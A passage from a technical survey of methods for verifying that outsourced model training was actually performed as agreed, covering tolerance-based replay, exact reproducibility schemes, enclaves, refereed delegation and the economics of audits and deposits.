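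Setting the boundary requires running a short stretch of honest training and replaying it on different kinds of hardware. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA GPU types, from the L4 to the RTX 5090, and one from AMD. They took the largest difference for each gradient value and computed the percentiles from these maxima. When checking training, they multiply the boundary by three as a safety margin. Differences between honest runs are larger early in training, so a boundary based on the first hundred iterations tends to be generous later.

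The auditor can compare a random sample of values instead of all of them. For a layer with 24.9 million weights, computing the percentiles takes 7.3 seconds using every value and 0.035 seconds using a random sample of 200,000, and the resulting boundary is nearly the same. The auditor draws the sample after the provider has committed.

### How often OVIG rejects honest work

In the main test, Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on 100 honest iterations and applied it, without the safety margin, to the next 3,000. They did this for seven set-ups, which differed in the model, the trained layer or the maximum text length. The highest false rejection rate was 0.433 per cent (13 of 3,000 iterations), for an image generator.

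They also tested whether a boundary with the safety margin would work under conditions it wasn't calibrated for. Changing the GPU caused no false rejections, and changing the trained layers or the length of the text caused at most one in 1,000. Changing the dataset had a larger effect when a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems was applied to general instructions, where it rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals, but calibrating on general instructions and testing on mathematics problems caused no rejections. The false rejection rate averaged 0.055 per cent over all combinations.

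These rates are for single intervals, and an audit rejects the run if any sampled interval fails. An audit with 29 checks would therefore reject about 12 per cent of honest runs at a rate of 0.433 per cent, and about 27 per cent at a rate of 1.1 per cent. At the average rate of 0.055 per cent, it would reject 1.6 per cent of honest runs, about three times the target of 0.5 per cent per audit.

The safety margin should lower the false-rejection rate in the main test, but the experiments are too small to show by how much. In the attack tests, which used the margin, Su and colleagues saw no false rejections among the 800 honest intervals in each training record, but the true rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent. A client who plans many checks would need a much longer honest run to measure the rate accurately.

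### What OVIG detects

Su and colleagues tested OVIG against four departures from the agreed procedure. Three were the shortcuts described in the introduction, such as dropping a tenth of each batch. The fourth was a slight change to the data, either to one token of a text or to a tenth of an image's pixels. In each test, they put one of these deviations into 200 of 1,000 intervals, and OVIG rejected all the altered intervals. With one-iteration intervals, the gradient differences averaged between 700 and two million times the boundary, so ordinary work-skipping is easy to tell from rounding.

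The steered updates are a harder test, because the provider knows the boundary and stays just inside it. None of the 100 targets changed in any of the three models. In the main test with Qwen3-4B, 100 steered iterations typically closed about 1/70,000 of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. If the effect added up steadily, changing a typical target would take about seven million iterations. This particular attack therefore gains very little from OVIG's tolerance, although Xia and colleagues' objection to tolerances is right in principle.

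A provider might gain more from another attack, because OVIG is designed to catch only deviations that are visible in the gradients, and some changes to the weights are not. For example, some language models keep the input weights for each word in a separate table. If a word does not occur in the comparison batch, the gradient for its weights is zero, whatever those weights are. The provider can work out the batch in advance from the public task, so it could overwrite the weights of a rare word that isn't in it. The two gradients would still match, and the next replay would start from the altered table. Su and colleagues do not test this case. The auditor could catch it by comparing the weights as well as the gradients, at least if the change is larger than rounding would explain.

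The boundary also comes from experiments rather than a theorem. Su and colleagues warn that it may stop working after large changes to the model, training procedure, software or hardware.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

If the provider and the auditor get exactly the same numbers, the auditor needs no tolerance. It can hash its own result and compare that hash with the provider's. A difference of even one bit between the results is then evidence of a false iteration or a faulty set-up. Honest work should never fail this test, so the client can check hundreds of iterations without rejecting honest providers more often.

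Srivastava and colleagues get exact matches by having the provider record how it rounded certain numbers. The provider and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few bits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when a value lies almost halfway between two numbers that the 32-bit format can store. If the format could store only whole numbers, a provider with 2.4999 would round to 2 and an auditor with 2.5001 would round to 3. The provider therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

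The auditor can't always copy the provider's rounding direction. If the provider computes 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who computes 3.0001 and also rounds up would get 4. The provider therefore records a direction only for values far enough from the nearest storable number, and marks the rest "ignore".

With this method, every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The record takes 91 to 96 megabytes per iteration for the image classifier and 18 to 20 megabytes for the language model, whose record comes to about 200 gigabytes over 10,000 iterations. Almost all of the record goes unused, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per iteration, but the provider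 can't tell in advance which values those will be.

A dishonest provider could choose rounding directions to suit itself. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it little freedom, because the auditor follows the recorded direction only where its own value is also near the halfway point. The auditor has to test for this explicitly, since a provider could otherwise make it round 2.2 up to 3. Even with the test, a provider could choose among the models that different roundings produce, and the researchers do not determine what it could achieve by doing so.

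### Adding in a fixed order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rounding method fails if two GPUs' results ever differ by more than the extra precision can absorb. Its system, which settles disputes between providers who report different results, instead makes every machine add numbers in the same order.

In a matrix product, only the additions within each entry have to follow a fixed order. The first layer of VeriML's digit network computes 16,384 sums of 784 terms each. A GPU can compute all these sums in parallel while adding the terms of each one in sequence. This uses most of the GPU's capacity when there are many sums, but small matrices leave much of it idle.

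Arun and colleagues tested their library, RepOps, on NVIDIA's T4, RTX 3090 and A100. Training a language model with one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than with standard software on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on a T4. Low-rank fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters took 126 per cent longer on an A100 with more memory. The standard software also used 32-bit precision, but most large models train in 16-bit formats, which are much faster on such GPUs. In principle the method works with shorter formats, but this version supported only 32-bit numbers, because GPUs follow a common standard for them more consistently. It also supported only one GPU per run.

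OPEN-1B, from September 2026, removes both limits. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters for 80,957 iterations on 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay an iteration on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. Where machines behave differently, all of them follow the least capable one. For example, every machine replaces extremely small numbers with zero because Apple's GPUs do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so it stays the same however a machine divides the work. The order of the data and the order in which the 48 GPUs combine their gradients are also fixed.

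The run provided a test because engineering problems forced the researchers to restart from a checkpoint several times. They validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated iterations with the original hashes.

Most of the matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers and sum the results as 32-bit integers. These sums are exact, so their order doesn't matter. Using 16-bit arithmetic instead would have made each iteration about 70 per cent slower. But training in 8 bits was unstable at first, so the researchers had to change how the model scales its weights. As with VeriML's substitutes for the sigmoid, a client who wants an auditable run may have to accept a different training procedure.

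Training took almost 28 days. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, each GPU performed very roughly 30 trillion useful operations per second, about 3 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Well-tuned training runs commonly reach a third of peak or more. Reproducibility probably explains much, though not necessarily all, of this gap.

Replaying an iteration on one device is also slow, because each iteration processes millions of tokens. One that took the cluster 28 seconds would take a single H100 about 22 minutes, and a laptop far longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore expect many volunteers to check different iterations.

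### Imitating the provider's GPU

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, lets the auditor reproduce the GPU's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing the provider's matrix multiplication.

The difficulty is that NVIDIA does not fully document how its GPUs add and round numbers in their tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices. For each entry of a 16 × 16 block, a tensor core adds 16 products to a running total. To find the order of these additions, Badash and colleagues choose a group of the 17 numbers, set them to huge values that cancel out, and make the rest tiny. If the GPU adds the group separately, the huge values cancel and the tiny ones survive. If it adds a tiny value before the huge ones have cancelled, rounding removes that value, just as it removed the 1 in the three-number sum. Further tests show how the GPU rounds and how it treats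 numbers close to zero.

The simulator matched the GPU in every test, including products of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It covers three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and three number formats with 8 or 16 bits. The provider has to disclose which GPU it used.

Hawkeye reproduces only matrix products. To recompute a complete training iteration, the auditor also needs exact versions of the other operations and the order in which the provider's software combined the blocks. An ordinary processor that simulates a GPU's rounding step by step is much slower than the GPU, so the method suits audits of a few iterations or parts of iterations.

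### Using the same type of machine

In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues avoid differences between GPUs by requiring the auditor to use the same type of accelerator and the same software as the provider. Exact replay then requires only deterministic settings and a complete record of the training state. In low-rank fine-tuning of three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed iterations matched the originals bit for bit. For the two models trained both with and without ReplayAudit, accuracy differed by at most 0.011 percentage points.

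The deterministic settings slow down every iteration, not just the sampled ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with the audit record took 13.4 per cent longer with texts of 512 tokens, 25.9 per cent with 1,024 and 49.9 per cent with 2,048. Hashing the states and writing the record account for less than one percentage point of the increase. For a run of 10,000 iterations, making the training repeatable therefore takes far more computation than replaying 13 of them. OVIG avoids this slowdown because the provider can train with its usual software.

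The table shows the hardware on which the researchers tested or support each method.

| Method | Provider's hardware | Auditor's hardware | What changes in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | Nine NVIDIA GPU types, one AMD | Any of the ten | Nothing | Within a boundary |
| Rounding records (Srivastava and colleagues) | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | Any of the three | 64-bit arithmetic, rounding records | Exact |
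| Verde | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | Any of the three | Fixed order, 32-bit, one GPU | Exact |
| OPEN-1B | 48 H100s | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | Fixed order, mostly 8-bit products | Exact |
| Hawkeye | Three generations of NVIDIA GPUs | Ordinary processors | Nothing in the matrix products | Exact, matrix products only |
| ReplayAudit | NVIDIA GPUs | Same type and software | Deterministic settings | Exact |

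A client worried about work-skipping can use OVIG, since a few checks are enough and the shortcuts in its tests exceeded the boundary by a wide margin. Catching rarer tampering takes hundreds of checks and calls for an exact method, because over that many checks even a small false rejection rate would fail many honest providers. But exact replay is more sensitive to set-up mistakes. If a software update changes the order of additions in one sum, every honest iteration that uses it may fail. An auditor checking two years later would need the old software and, with ReplayAudit, a GPU of the same type.

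## Who does the checking and what they see

A replay requires the weights, so it suits a client who will own the model, but not a provider who fine-tunes a secret model and sells access to it. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights hidden but takes far longer. Researchers have therefore proposed that a committee, a protected processor in the provider's own building, or a second provider do the checking, and each option changes whom the client has to trust.

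### The client or a committee

A client who replays the sampled segments doesn't have to trust anyone else's verdict. For each segment drawn in SciCheck, the verifier receives the weights at the start and end, the optimizer values and the list of batches. Weights from late in the run may be almost as good as the finished model, so a client who receives them could keep them and refuse to pay. SciCheck also collects gradient statistics, which reveal far less (13 numbers per batch plus one per layer), but checks based on them missed fabricated runs.

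However, other people have to trust the client's report. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the verifying scientist follows the procedure, and they leave dishonest or colluding verifiers to future work.

In OVIG, a committee with an odd number of members replays the sampled intervals, and Su and colleagues assume that most of the members are honest. If a fifth of the candidates are dishonest and members are drawn at random, a committee of five has a dishonest majority about 6 per cent of the time, and a committee of 21 about 0.1 per cent of the time. The members see the weights, optimizer values and data they need for the replay, and OVIG does not protect the data's privacy during disputes.

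OVIG's committee members all replay the same sample of stages. *SEDULity* (2025) proposes a blockchain that uses its members' computing power for training, and each member draws its own sample to check. If one of a run's 100 stages is false and ten members each check five, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 5 per cent if they all check the same five. When one member reports a false stage, the others replay it too, so a lone member can't easily get an honest run rejected. But a dishonest member can keep quiet about a false stage that nobody else has drawn.

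### AFTUNE: recomputing a block inside an enclave

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues presented in March 2026, is for clients who never receive the weights. The check runs on the provider's servers in an enclave, the protected area of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The client uses remote attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed checking program, then tells it which part of the training to recompute. The enclave reads the weights, recomputes that part and returns only the verdict.

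The enclave used to test AFTUNE had 16 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would fill all of it. AFTUNE therefore divides the run by layers as well as by iterations. If a model has 32 layers and trains for 128 iterations, blocks of four layers by eight iterations give 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

To recompute one block, the enclave needs the values that enter or leave that block. In the forward pass, each layer sends its output values, called activations, to the next layer, and in the backward pass, gradients move in the opposite direction. Weights and optimizer values enter at the block's first iteration and leave after its last. The provider saves these boundary values and sends the client their hashes. It can discard most of the values computed inside a block, because the enclave can recompute them from the boundary values.

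After training, the client picks some blocks at random. For each one, the enclave checks that the saved values match the committed hashes, runs the layers forwards and backwards, updates the weights and compares the results with the saved outputs. The hashes must match exactly, but the recomputed values only have to be close, because the enclave's processor rounds differently from a GPU.

Since the provider computed the hashes, a passed check shows only that the block's recorded inputs lead to its recorded outputs. The same committed values serve as one block's outputs and a neighbouring block's inputs. The chain starts from the client's own hashes of the data and a hash of the base model that the provider must publish before the two sides agree on a job, so the provider can't choose the starting values freely. A provider who fabricates part of the run therefore leaves at least one block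 whose outputs don't follow from its inputs.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a client who checks 1 per cent of a run with 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false. The first of the ten draws misses the false blocks with probability 900/1,000, the second with probability 899/999, and so on down to 891/991. Their product is 0.347, so the client catches the provider about 65 per cent of the time. Thirty draws would raise this to 96 per cent.

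A provider can commit to made-up values, so the existence of the commitments does not prove that training took place, contrary to what Jin and colleagues write. They advise the client to wait until training is over before checking, since a provider who sees the enclave at work earlier can learn how often the client checks and which blocks it prefers.

### What AFTUNE costs and what its tolerance allows

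Jin and colleagues tested two language models and two image models on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and ran the enclave on an Intel Xeon processor. The table shows results for full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, and its storage figures are for 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Block (layers × iterations) | Extra training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
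| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 8 × 8 | 44% | 19 GB | 26 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 16 × 8 | 31% | 3 GB | 15 s |

Training ViT-Large entirely inside the enclave took 31 times as long as ordinary training. AFTUNE's overhead for the Llama model rises from 21 to 33 per cent with AdamW, which has more values to save and hash, and falls to about 16 per cent with low-rank fine-tuning. Larger blocks also reduce the overhead, but changes to a few layers are then harder to find.

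Storage may be the bigger obstacle. The client in the introduction paid for three passes over 100,000 samples. At the Llama model's storage rate, the provider would have to keep about 21 terabytes until the audit.

The enclave is also slow. For the Llama model, training on 2,048 examples takes about a minute, while one enclave needs five and a half minutes to check 5 per cent of the blocks, or about seven. But seven blocks are enough to catch a provider who skips half of a much longer run, and several enclaves can check different blocks at once without using any GPUs.

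AFTUNE measures closeness by relative L2 distance, which leaves a provider some room to tamper. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest weight change that would plant a hidden trigger or alter one chosen answer, and found that it was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error in training. However, they tested only a single change, not the kind of gradual drift that passed a check on weight distance in Su and colleagues' tests.

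If the client doesn't have the weights, the provider could also fine-tune the model honestly and then answer the client's queries with a cheaper one. AFTUNE can check answers in the same way, by recomputing a few layers for one query. For the two language models, recording the values needed for a check slowed responses by 4 to 15 per cent, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. In 16-bit precision, rounding errors could be as large as the changes needed to alter an answer, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits here.

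### Enclaves that take part in every iteration

AFTUNE's enclave does no work until the audit. In *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), an early version of the idea, the enclave takes part in every iteration. It chooses the batch and the random numbers, and the GPU computes the gradients. The enclave then clips the gradients to a narrow range and updates the weights. It recomputes a random selection of iterations while the GPU continues training, and signs the final model if all of them pass.

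The clipping is meant to stop a provider from doing all the damage in one iteration. In tests with image classifiers, attackers could still plant backdoors, but they had to interfere in many iterations, which gave the random checks more chances to catch them. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that their method is 2 to 20 times as fast as training inside the enclave, with a detection probability of, for example, 99.9 per cent. If the enclave checks a tenth of all iterations, it reaches that probability only when the attack needs at least 66 false iterations. The client also has to accept the narrow clipping as part of the training procedure.

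In September 2026, Ge and colleagues proposed a similar division of work to guard against a company that might leave out the noise it promised to add for privacy. The enclave holds the weights, the optimizer values and the source of random numbers. In each iteration, the GPU computes a gradient for every example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length C, and sends the enclave their average. Only after it receives the average, the enclave randomly selects whether to check the iteration, with a 10 per cent probability of checking. The enclave adds the noise itself, then reveals the seed so that the GPU can make the same update to its own copy of the weights.

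The company therefore can't omit the noise or choose a gradient that cancels it. The checks wait in a queue while training continues, and the enclave issues a certificate only after they all pass. A regulator can rely on the certificate without seeing the private data.

Ge and colleagues also limit how far a company can push the model by staying within the tolerance. For each checked iteration, the enclave measures the distance between the submitted gradient and its own result, as a fraction of C. For the RoBERTa language models, it then applies these rules:

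- If the distance is at most 0.0016, the enclave accepts the gradient and adds the distance to a running total. It stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit.
- If the distance is larger, it recomputes the gradient in 64-bit precision. It accepts a distance of up to 0.01185 from this new result but counts the case, and stops the run if there are too many.
- If the distance is still larger, it stops the run at once.

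The second rule exists because a few honest iterations differ far more than the rest, typically when the length of an example's gradient is almost exactly C. If a single tolerance were wide enough to accept those iterations, a company could deviate by that much in every iteration. Over the 15,330 iterations of one RoBERTa run, these deviations could add up to 182, where 1 is roughly the effect of one completely forged iteration.

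The totals, which Ge and colleagues call ledgers, cover only checked iterations. But the company doesn't know which iterations will be checked, so the totals also limit what it can do in the others. For RoBERTa, the company has at most a 5 per cent chance of accumulating more than 5.48 within the tolerance and still getting its certificate. The corresponding limits are 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for an image classifier.

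Training the language models on one GPU, with an AMD enclave that had 64 processors and 512 gigabytes of memory, took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than ordinary private training. Checking 15 per cent of iterations instead of 10 raised this to 12 to 30 per cent, because the enclave began to fall behind. These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so the enclave can hold all the weights. Larger models would need something like AFTUNE's blocks.

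When the enclave checks 10 per cent of iterations, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting forgery if 50 iterations are completely forged, but only a 10 per cent chance if one is. Ge and colleagues tolerate rare forgeries, which barely improved the model in the tests described earlier and did not measurably expose the people in the data. But their theorem also covers a more harmful case, in which a forged gradient depends as strongly as possible on one person's record. For one of their datasets, with 18,025 records and 5,630 iterations, one such gradient could multiply ε, the standard measure of privacy loss, by about 480. A company that only wants a better model has little reason to forge a gradient like this, but if a company did so once, the scheme would probably miss it.

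AFTUNE, GOAT and the scheme by Ge and colleagues all assume that the enclave works as its manufacturer promises, even when the provider has physical access to the chip. Someone who extracted the enclave's signing keys could sign a passing result for every check, however many the client ordered.

### Two providers and a referee

A client can avoid both sampling and enclaves by ordering the same training from two providers. If both return the same model, the client accepts it. If the models differ, at least one provider has made a mistake or cheated, and a referee finds out which. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs. Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in Verde (2025), where the client can act as referee even if it cannot train the model.

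Suppose the job has 100,000 iterations. The providers agree on the initial state and disagree on the final one, so there must be a first iteration where their records differ. The referee compares their hashes for iteration 50,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later; otherwise, it began at that iteration or earlier. Each comparison halves the range, so 17 comparisons are enough to search up to 131,072 iterations.

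This assumes that both providers have a hash for every iteration. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer values of a model with 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor, which adds up to 17 days over 100,000 iterations. Verde's providers therefore save only a few checkpoints and recompute the other states they need if there is a dispute. With 100 checkpoints, the first comparison narrows the search to 1,000 iterations. The providers rerun those and record every tenth state, then rerun the ten iterations that remain. They repeat 1,010 iterations, about 1 per cent of the run. The referee compares up to about 200 pairs of hashes instead of 17, but each hash is tiny. The 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes, even without the optimizer values.

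The two providers now agree on the state before one iteration but disagree on the state after it. Recomputing that iteration could still be too much work for the referee, so Verde divides it into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one addition. Each provider lists the hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The list has to match the hash the provider already gave for that iteration, so the provider can't change its earlier claim. The referee then looks for the first entry where the two lists differ.

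In the first hand-worked iteration, the two examples gave (−2, −4) and (−6, −2), which average to (−4, −3). If one provider leaves the second example out of the average, it reports (−2, −4). The two providers' lists then match on the predictions, the errors and the two products, but differ on the average. The referee obtains the two products, averages them and sees which provider is wrong.

The referee can settle some disagreements without calculating anything. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the earlier operation or checkpoint that supplied it. If the referee does have to recompute an operation, doing so for a typical language model takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

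The method finds a single false iteration because any false iteration that changes the final state makes the providers' final hashes differ, which causes a dispute. The search is then certain to find that iteration. If one iteration in 100,000 were false, a random sample of 13 would find it in about one of every 7,700 audits.

This requires a second complete training run. Two honest providers must also get identical numbers, or every job would end in a dispute. Verde fixes the order of additions to ensure this, which caused a 67 per cent slowdown on an A100 GPU. With that slowdown, the two runs together take about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run.

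The guarantee also requires one of the two providers to be honest, though the client doesn't need to know which. If they collude, or both rely on the same compromised data centre, they may return the same false model, and then no dispute arises. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. Using more providers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but each one adds another full training run.

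*TAO* (2025) uses a similar search for machines whose results differ slightly. It accepts differences within a tolerance set for each kind of operation. Once the search reaches a single operation, either the referee checks the result against a mathematical limit on rounding error, or a committee votes using limits measured in practice. Providers can therefore use different hardware and don't have to fix the order of additions, but a deviation within the tolerance no longer causes a dispute.

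### Trust, disclosure and the single false iteration

| Arrangement | Whom or what the client must trust | Who else sees the weights | Is a single false iteration found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client replays a sample | Nobody else | The client, at the sampled points | Rarely |
| Committee replays a sample (OVIG) | Most of the members | The members, at the sampled points | Rarely |
| Enclave checks after training (AFTUNE) | The chip and its physical protection | Nobody | Rarely |
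| Enclave checks during training (Ge and colleagues) | The chip and its physical protection | Nobody during training | One time in ten |
| Two providers and a referee (Verde) | One of the two providers | The second provider, throughout | Yes, if it changes the result |

The owner of a proprietary model will rarely agree to a second provider, because that provider would need the weights. The client must then rely on an enclave, and can be sure of finding a single false iteration only if the enclave recomputes every block. For the Llama model in Jin and colleagues' tests, one enclave would need nearly two hours to recompute each minute of training.

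## Costs, deposits and penalties

A random audit misses most single alterations, but it can still deter a provider from cheating if the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. The client can increase that expected loss by paying for more checks, which makes detection more likely, or by withholding the fee and taking a deposit, so that the provider loses more if caught. The right mix depends on what the checks cost.

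### What an audit adds to the cost of training

Some of the work of auditing grows with the length of the run, however few iterations the client checks. The provider has to hash or fingerprint its states, store checkpoints until the audit and, with some methods, train more slowly so that a replay gives identical numbers. Other work grows with the number of iterations checked, because for each one someone has to rebuild the preceding state, prove or replay the iteration, and examine the result. The client may also have set-up work, such as generating keys or calibrating a tolerance.

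With AFTUNE and ReplayAudit, preparing a long run for the audit can take more computation than checking a few samples of it. In SciCheck, the verifier does most of the extra work.

### VeriML's break-even points

Zhao and colleagues give one condition for each party in VeriML. Let N be the number of iterations, c the number of challenges and m the number of iterations between checkpoints. The client takes time tₖ to generate the keys and tᵥ to check a proof. The provider takes tₚ to prove an iteration and tₑ to run it without a proof.

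A client who trained the model itself would need N·tₑ. With VeriML it generates the keys once and checks c proofs, so it saves time if

tₖ + c·tᵥ < N·tₑ

The provider has to rebuild the state before each sampled iteration. A randomly chosen iteration lies, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so this takes about m/2 iterations per challenge. The provider then makes the proofs. All this takes less time than the training did if

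(m/2)·c·tₑ + c·tₚ < N·tₑ

For the digit network with a batch of 128 images, generating the keys takes 33.4 seconds, producing a proof 16.7 seconds, checking it 1.231 seconds and running a training iteration 1.523 seconds. With 13 challenges, the client works for 33.4 + 13 × 1.231 = 49.4 seconds, so it saves time if the run has at least 33 iterations. With a checkpoint every 50 iterations, the provider reruns 25 iterations per challenge on average, or 325 in total. It also spends 217 seconds on proofs, the time of another 143 iterations. Together, the reruns and proofs take as long as 468 iterations, about one pass over the 60,000 training images.

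A provider does not make a profit from iteration 469 onwards. In a run of 468 iterations, the audit doubles the provider's work, and the fee has to cover the extra work. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the audit adds 4.7 per cent to the work.

The table applies both conditions to the timings Zhao and colleagues report for a batch size of 128, again with 13 challenges and a checkpoint every 50 iterations.

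| Algorithm | Keys | Proof | Check | Iteration | Client saves time from | Provider's audit work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.1 s | 0.51 s | 7.5 ms | 36 ms | 62 iterations | 509 iterations |
| Logistic regression | 2.2 s | 0.47 s | 7.6 ms | 37 ms | 63 | 490 |
| Neural network (digits) | 33.4 s | 16.7 s | 1,231 ms | 1,523 ms | 33 | 468 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 s | 0.47 s | 7.5 ms | 115 ms | 20 | 378 |
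| K-means (digits) | 27.3 s | 9.6 s | 106 ms | 1,253 ms | 23 | 425 |

In every row, the provider spends more time rerunning iterations than proving them. Saving checkpoints twice as often would cut the digit network's figure from 468 to about 305. This would double the storage, but 10,000 iterations of such a small network would still need only about 190 megabytes.

Each proof is 288 bytes, but the client also has to send the provider a proving key, which is 186 megabytes for the digit network. Zhao and colleagues suggest sending it while the provider is still training. This looks unwise with their version of Freivalds' check, because the key depends on a random vector that has to stay secret until the provider commits.

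### What "native" training means

Proving an iteration takes only 11 times as long as running it for VeriML's digit network, but about a thousand times as long for VeriLoRA's language models. VeriML's ratio is lower partly because its iterations are so slow. Zhao and colleagues measured what they call native execution by running the circuit in jsnark, the software they had used to build it, without producing a proof.

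Optimised training code on a desktop processor should need roughly a millisecond, rather than a second and a half, for the 32.5 million multiplications in one iteration's matrix products, and a GPU could be faster. But the keys and proofs would take as long as before. At a millisecond per iteration, the client's 49.4 seconds would be enough for about 49,000 iterations, or 105 passes over the images. The provider's 13 proofs would take as long as 217,000 iterations, or more than 460 passes. Hardly anyone would train such a small network for so long, so this client would do better to train it itself.

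For a linear regression run of 100,000 iterations, Zhao and colleagues report that the provider can prove its work in about 2.2 per cent of the native running time. But the timings they give, 11.7 seconds to rebuild the states and 6.6 seconds for the proofs, add up to about 0.5 per cent of the hour of training. They do not explain the difference of about a minute. Both shares are small, and the choice of baseline matters far more than this difference.

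### Storing fewer states

In VeriML, the provider reruns iterations only to get from a checkpoint to the iteration that the client drew at random. In OVIG, the committee checks a whole interval between two checkpoints, so every iteration it reruns counts towards the audit. Longer intervals therefore save storage in OVIG without wasting any reruns.

Su and colleagues calculated the effect of saving the training state less often in a million-iteration run with the language model Qwen3-4B. The provider trains only one of the model's matrices, with 24.9 million weights, using plain gradient descent. Each saved state takes about 100 megabytes. Saving one after every iteration would take 90.60 tebibytes (about 100 terabytes), while saving one every 2,000 iterations would take 46.48 gibibytes (about 50 gigabytes). If the committee audits 5 per cent of the intervals, saving less often also reduces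 the data each member receives from 8.83 tebibytes to 4.53 gibibytes.

These figures would be much larger for full fine-tuning. At 32 bits per weight, one state of a model with four billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so the same 501 states would take about 8 terabytes. Storing AdamW's running averages as well would triple that.

Longer intervals also save computation. With one-iteration intervals, a 5 per cent audit brings total computation to 16.5 times that of unverified training. The provider has to hash a million states, which by the reported totals takes about five times as long as the training, and the committee has to load and check 50,000 intervals. With intervals of 2,000 iterations, the total is 1.031 times the unverified figure if the committee audits 1 per cent of the run, 1.143 times at 5 per cent and 1.284 times at 10 per cent.

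The drawback is a coarser sample. A 5 per cent audit now checks 25 long intervals, so a provider who puts 2,000 false iterations into a single interval has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. If each interval were only one iteration long, the provider would have almost no chance of escaping detection.

The totals leave out publishing the task and calibrating the boundary for gradient differences. Su and colleagues suggest calibrating on about five intervals, replayed on each type of GPU. With intervals of 2,000 iterations and the ten GPU types they used, calibration takes 10,000 iterations of training and 100,000 of replay, together equal to 11 per cent of the run. If a client reuses the boundary for many jobs, this adds little computation to each. For a single job, it would raise the extra computation of a 5 per cent audit from 14 to about 25 per cent.

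The committee's share of the work also looks low. Five members who each replay 5 per cent of a run should together add 25 per cent to its work, but the total rises by only 14 per cent. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also estimate that, in the same setting, the rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues would take 4.75 times as much extra computation and about 1,150 times as much storage. The provider would have to record rounding decisions throughout the model, even though it trains only one matrix.

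### When honesty pays

In OVIG, the client places the fee R in escrow before training, and the provider puts up a deposit. If every sampled interval passes, the provider receives the fee and gets its deposit back. If any sampled interval fails, the provider loses the fee and pays a penalty L out of its deposit.

Let C be the cost of honest training and η the probability that an audit wrongly rejects an honest run. An honest provider can then expect to earn

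(1 − η)R − C − ηL

A dishonest provider spends a smaller amount C′, and the audit catches it with probability p. If the false model gets through, the provider may also gain something outside the contract, worth V. It can expect

(1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Honesty pays if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

The left side is the risk added by cheating, multiplied by what the provider stands to lose. The right side is the computation the provider saves plus the outside gain, weighted by the chance of not being caught.

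Suppose training costs $100, the fee is $120, and a provider skips 30 per cent of the iterations. Ten checks detect this 97.2 per cent of the time. If honest work is wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent of the time and there is no deposit, cheating saves $30 but raises the expected loss from withheld fees by $116. An honest provider expects a profit of $19.40, while the cheating provider expects a loss of $66.61. Even skipping 1 per cent of the iterations leaves a provider worse off than honest training, because it saves $1 and adds a 9 per cent risk of losing the $120 fee. Withholding the fee is enough to deter cheating in both cases, although a small deposit would still be useful for paying the committee when a run fails.

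If the provider alters one iteration in 100,000, ten checks have a 0.01 per cent chance of catching it, far below the false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent. The left side is then negative, so the inequality can't hold. A larger deposit makes this worse, because according to the formula an honest provider loses it more often than a dishonest one.

The formula slightly understates the advantage of honesty here because it assumes that a dishonest provider never suffers a false rejection. In fact, nearly all of that provider's iterations are honest and can fail by chance. With this correction, the altered run fails 0.51 per cent of the time and the honest one 0.50 per cent, so a large enough penalty would deter the provider in theory. If the alteration were worth $1,000 to the provider, the fee and penalty together would have to be about $10 million. An honest provider would then expect to lose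 about $50,000 per job to false rejections. No provider would sign such a contract, so the deposit fails with or without the correction.

### How large a deposit

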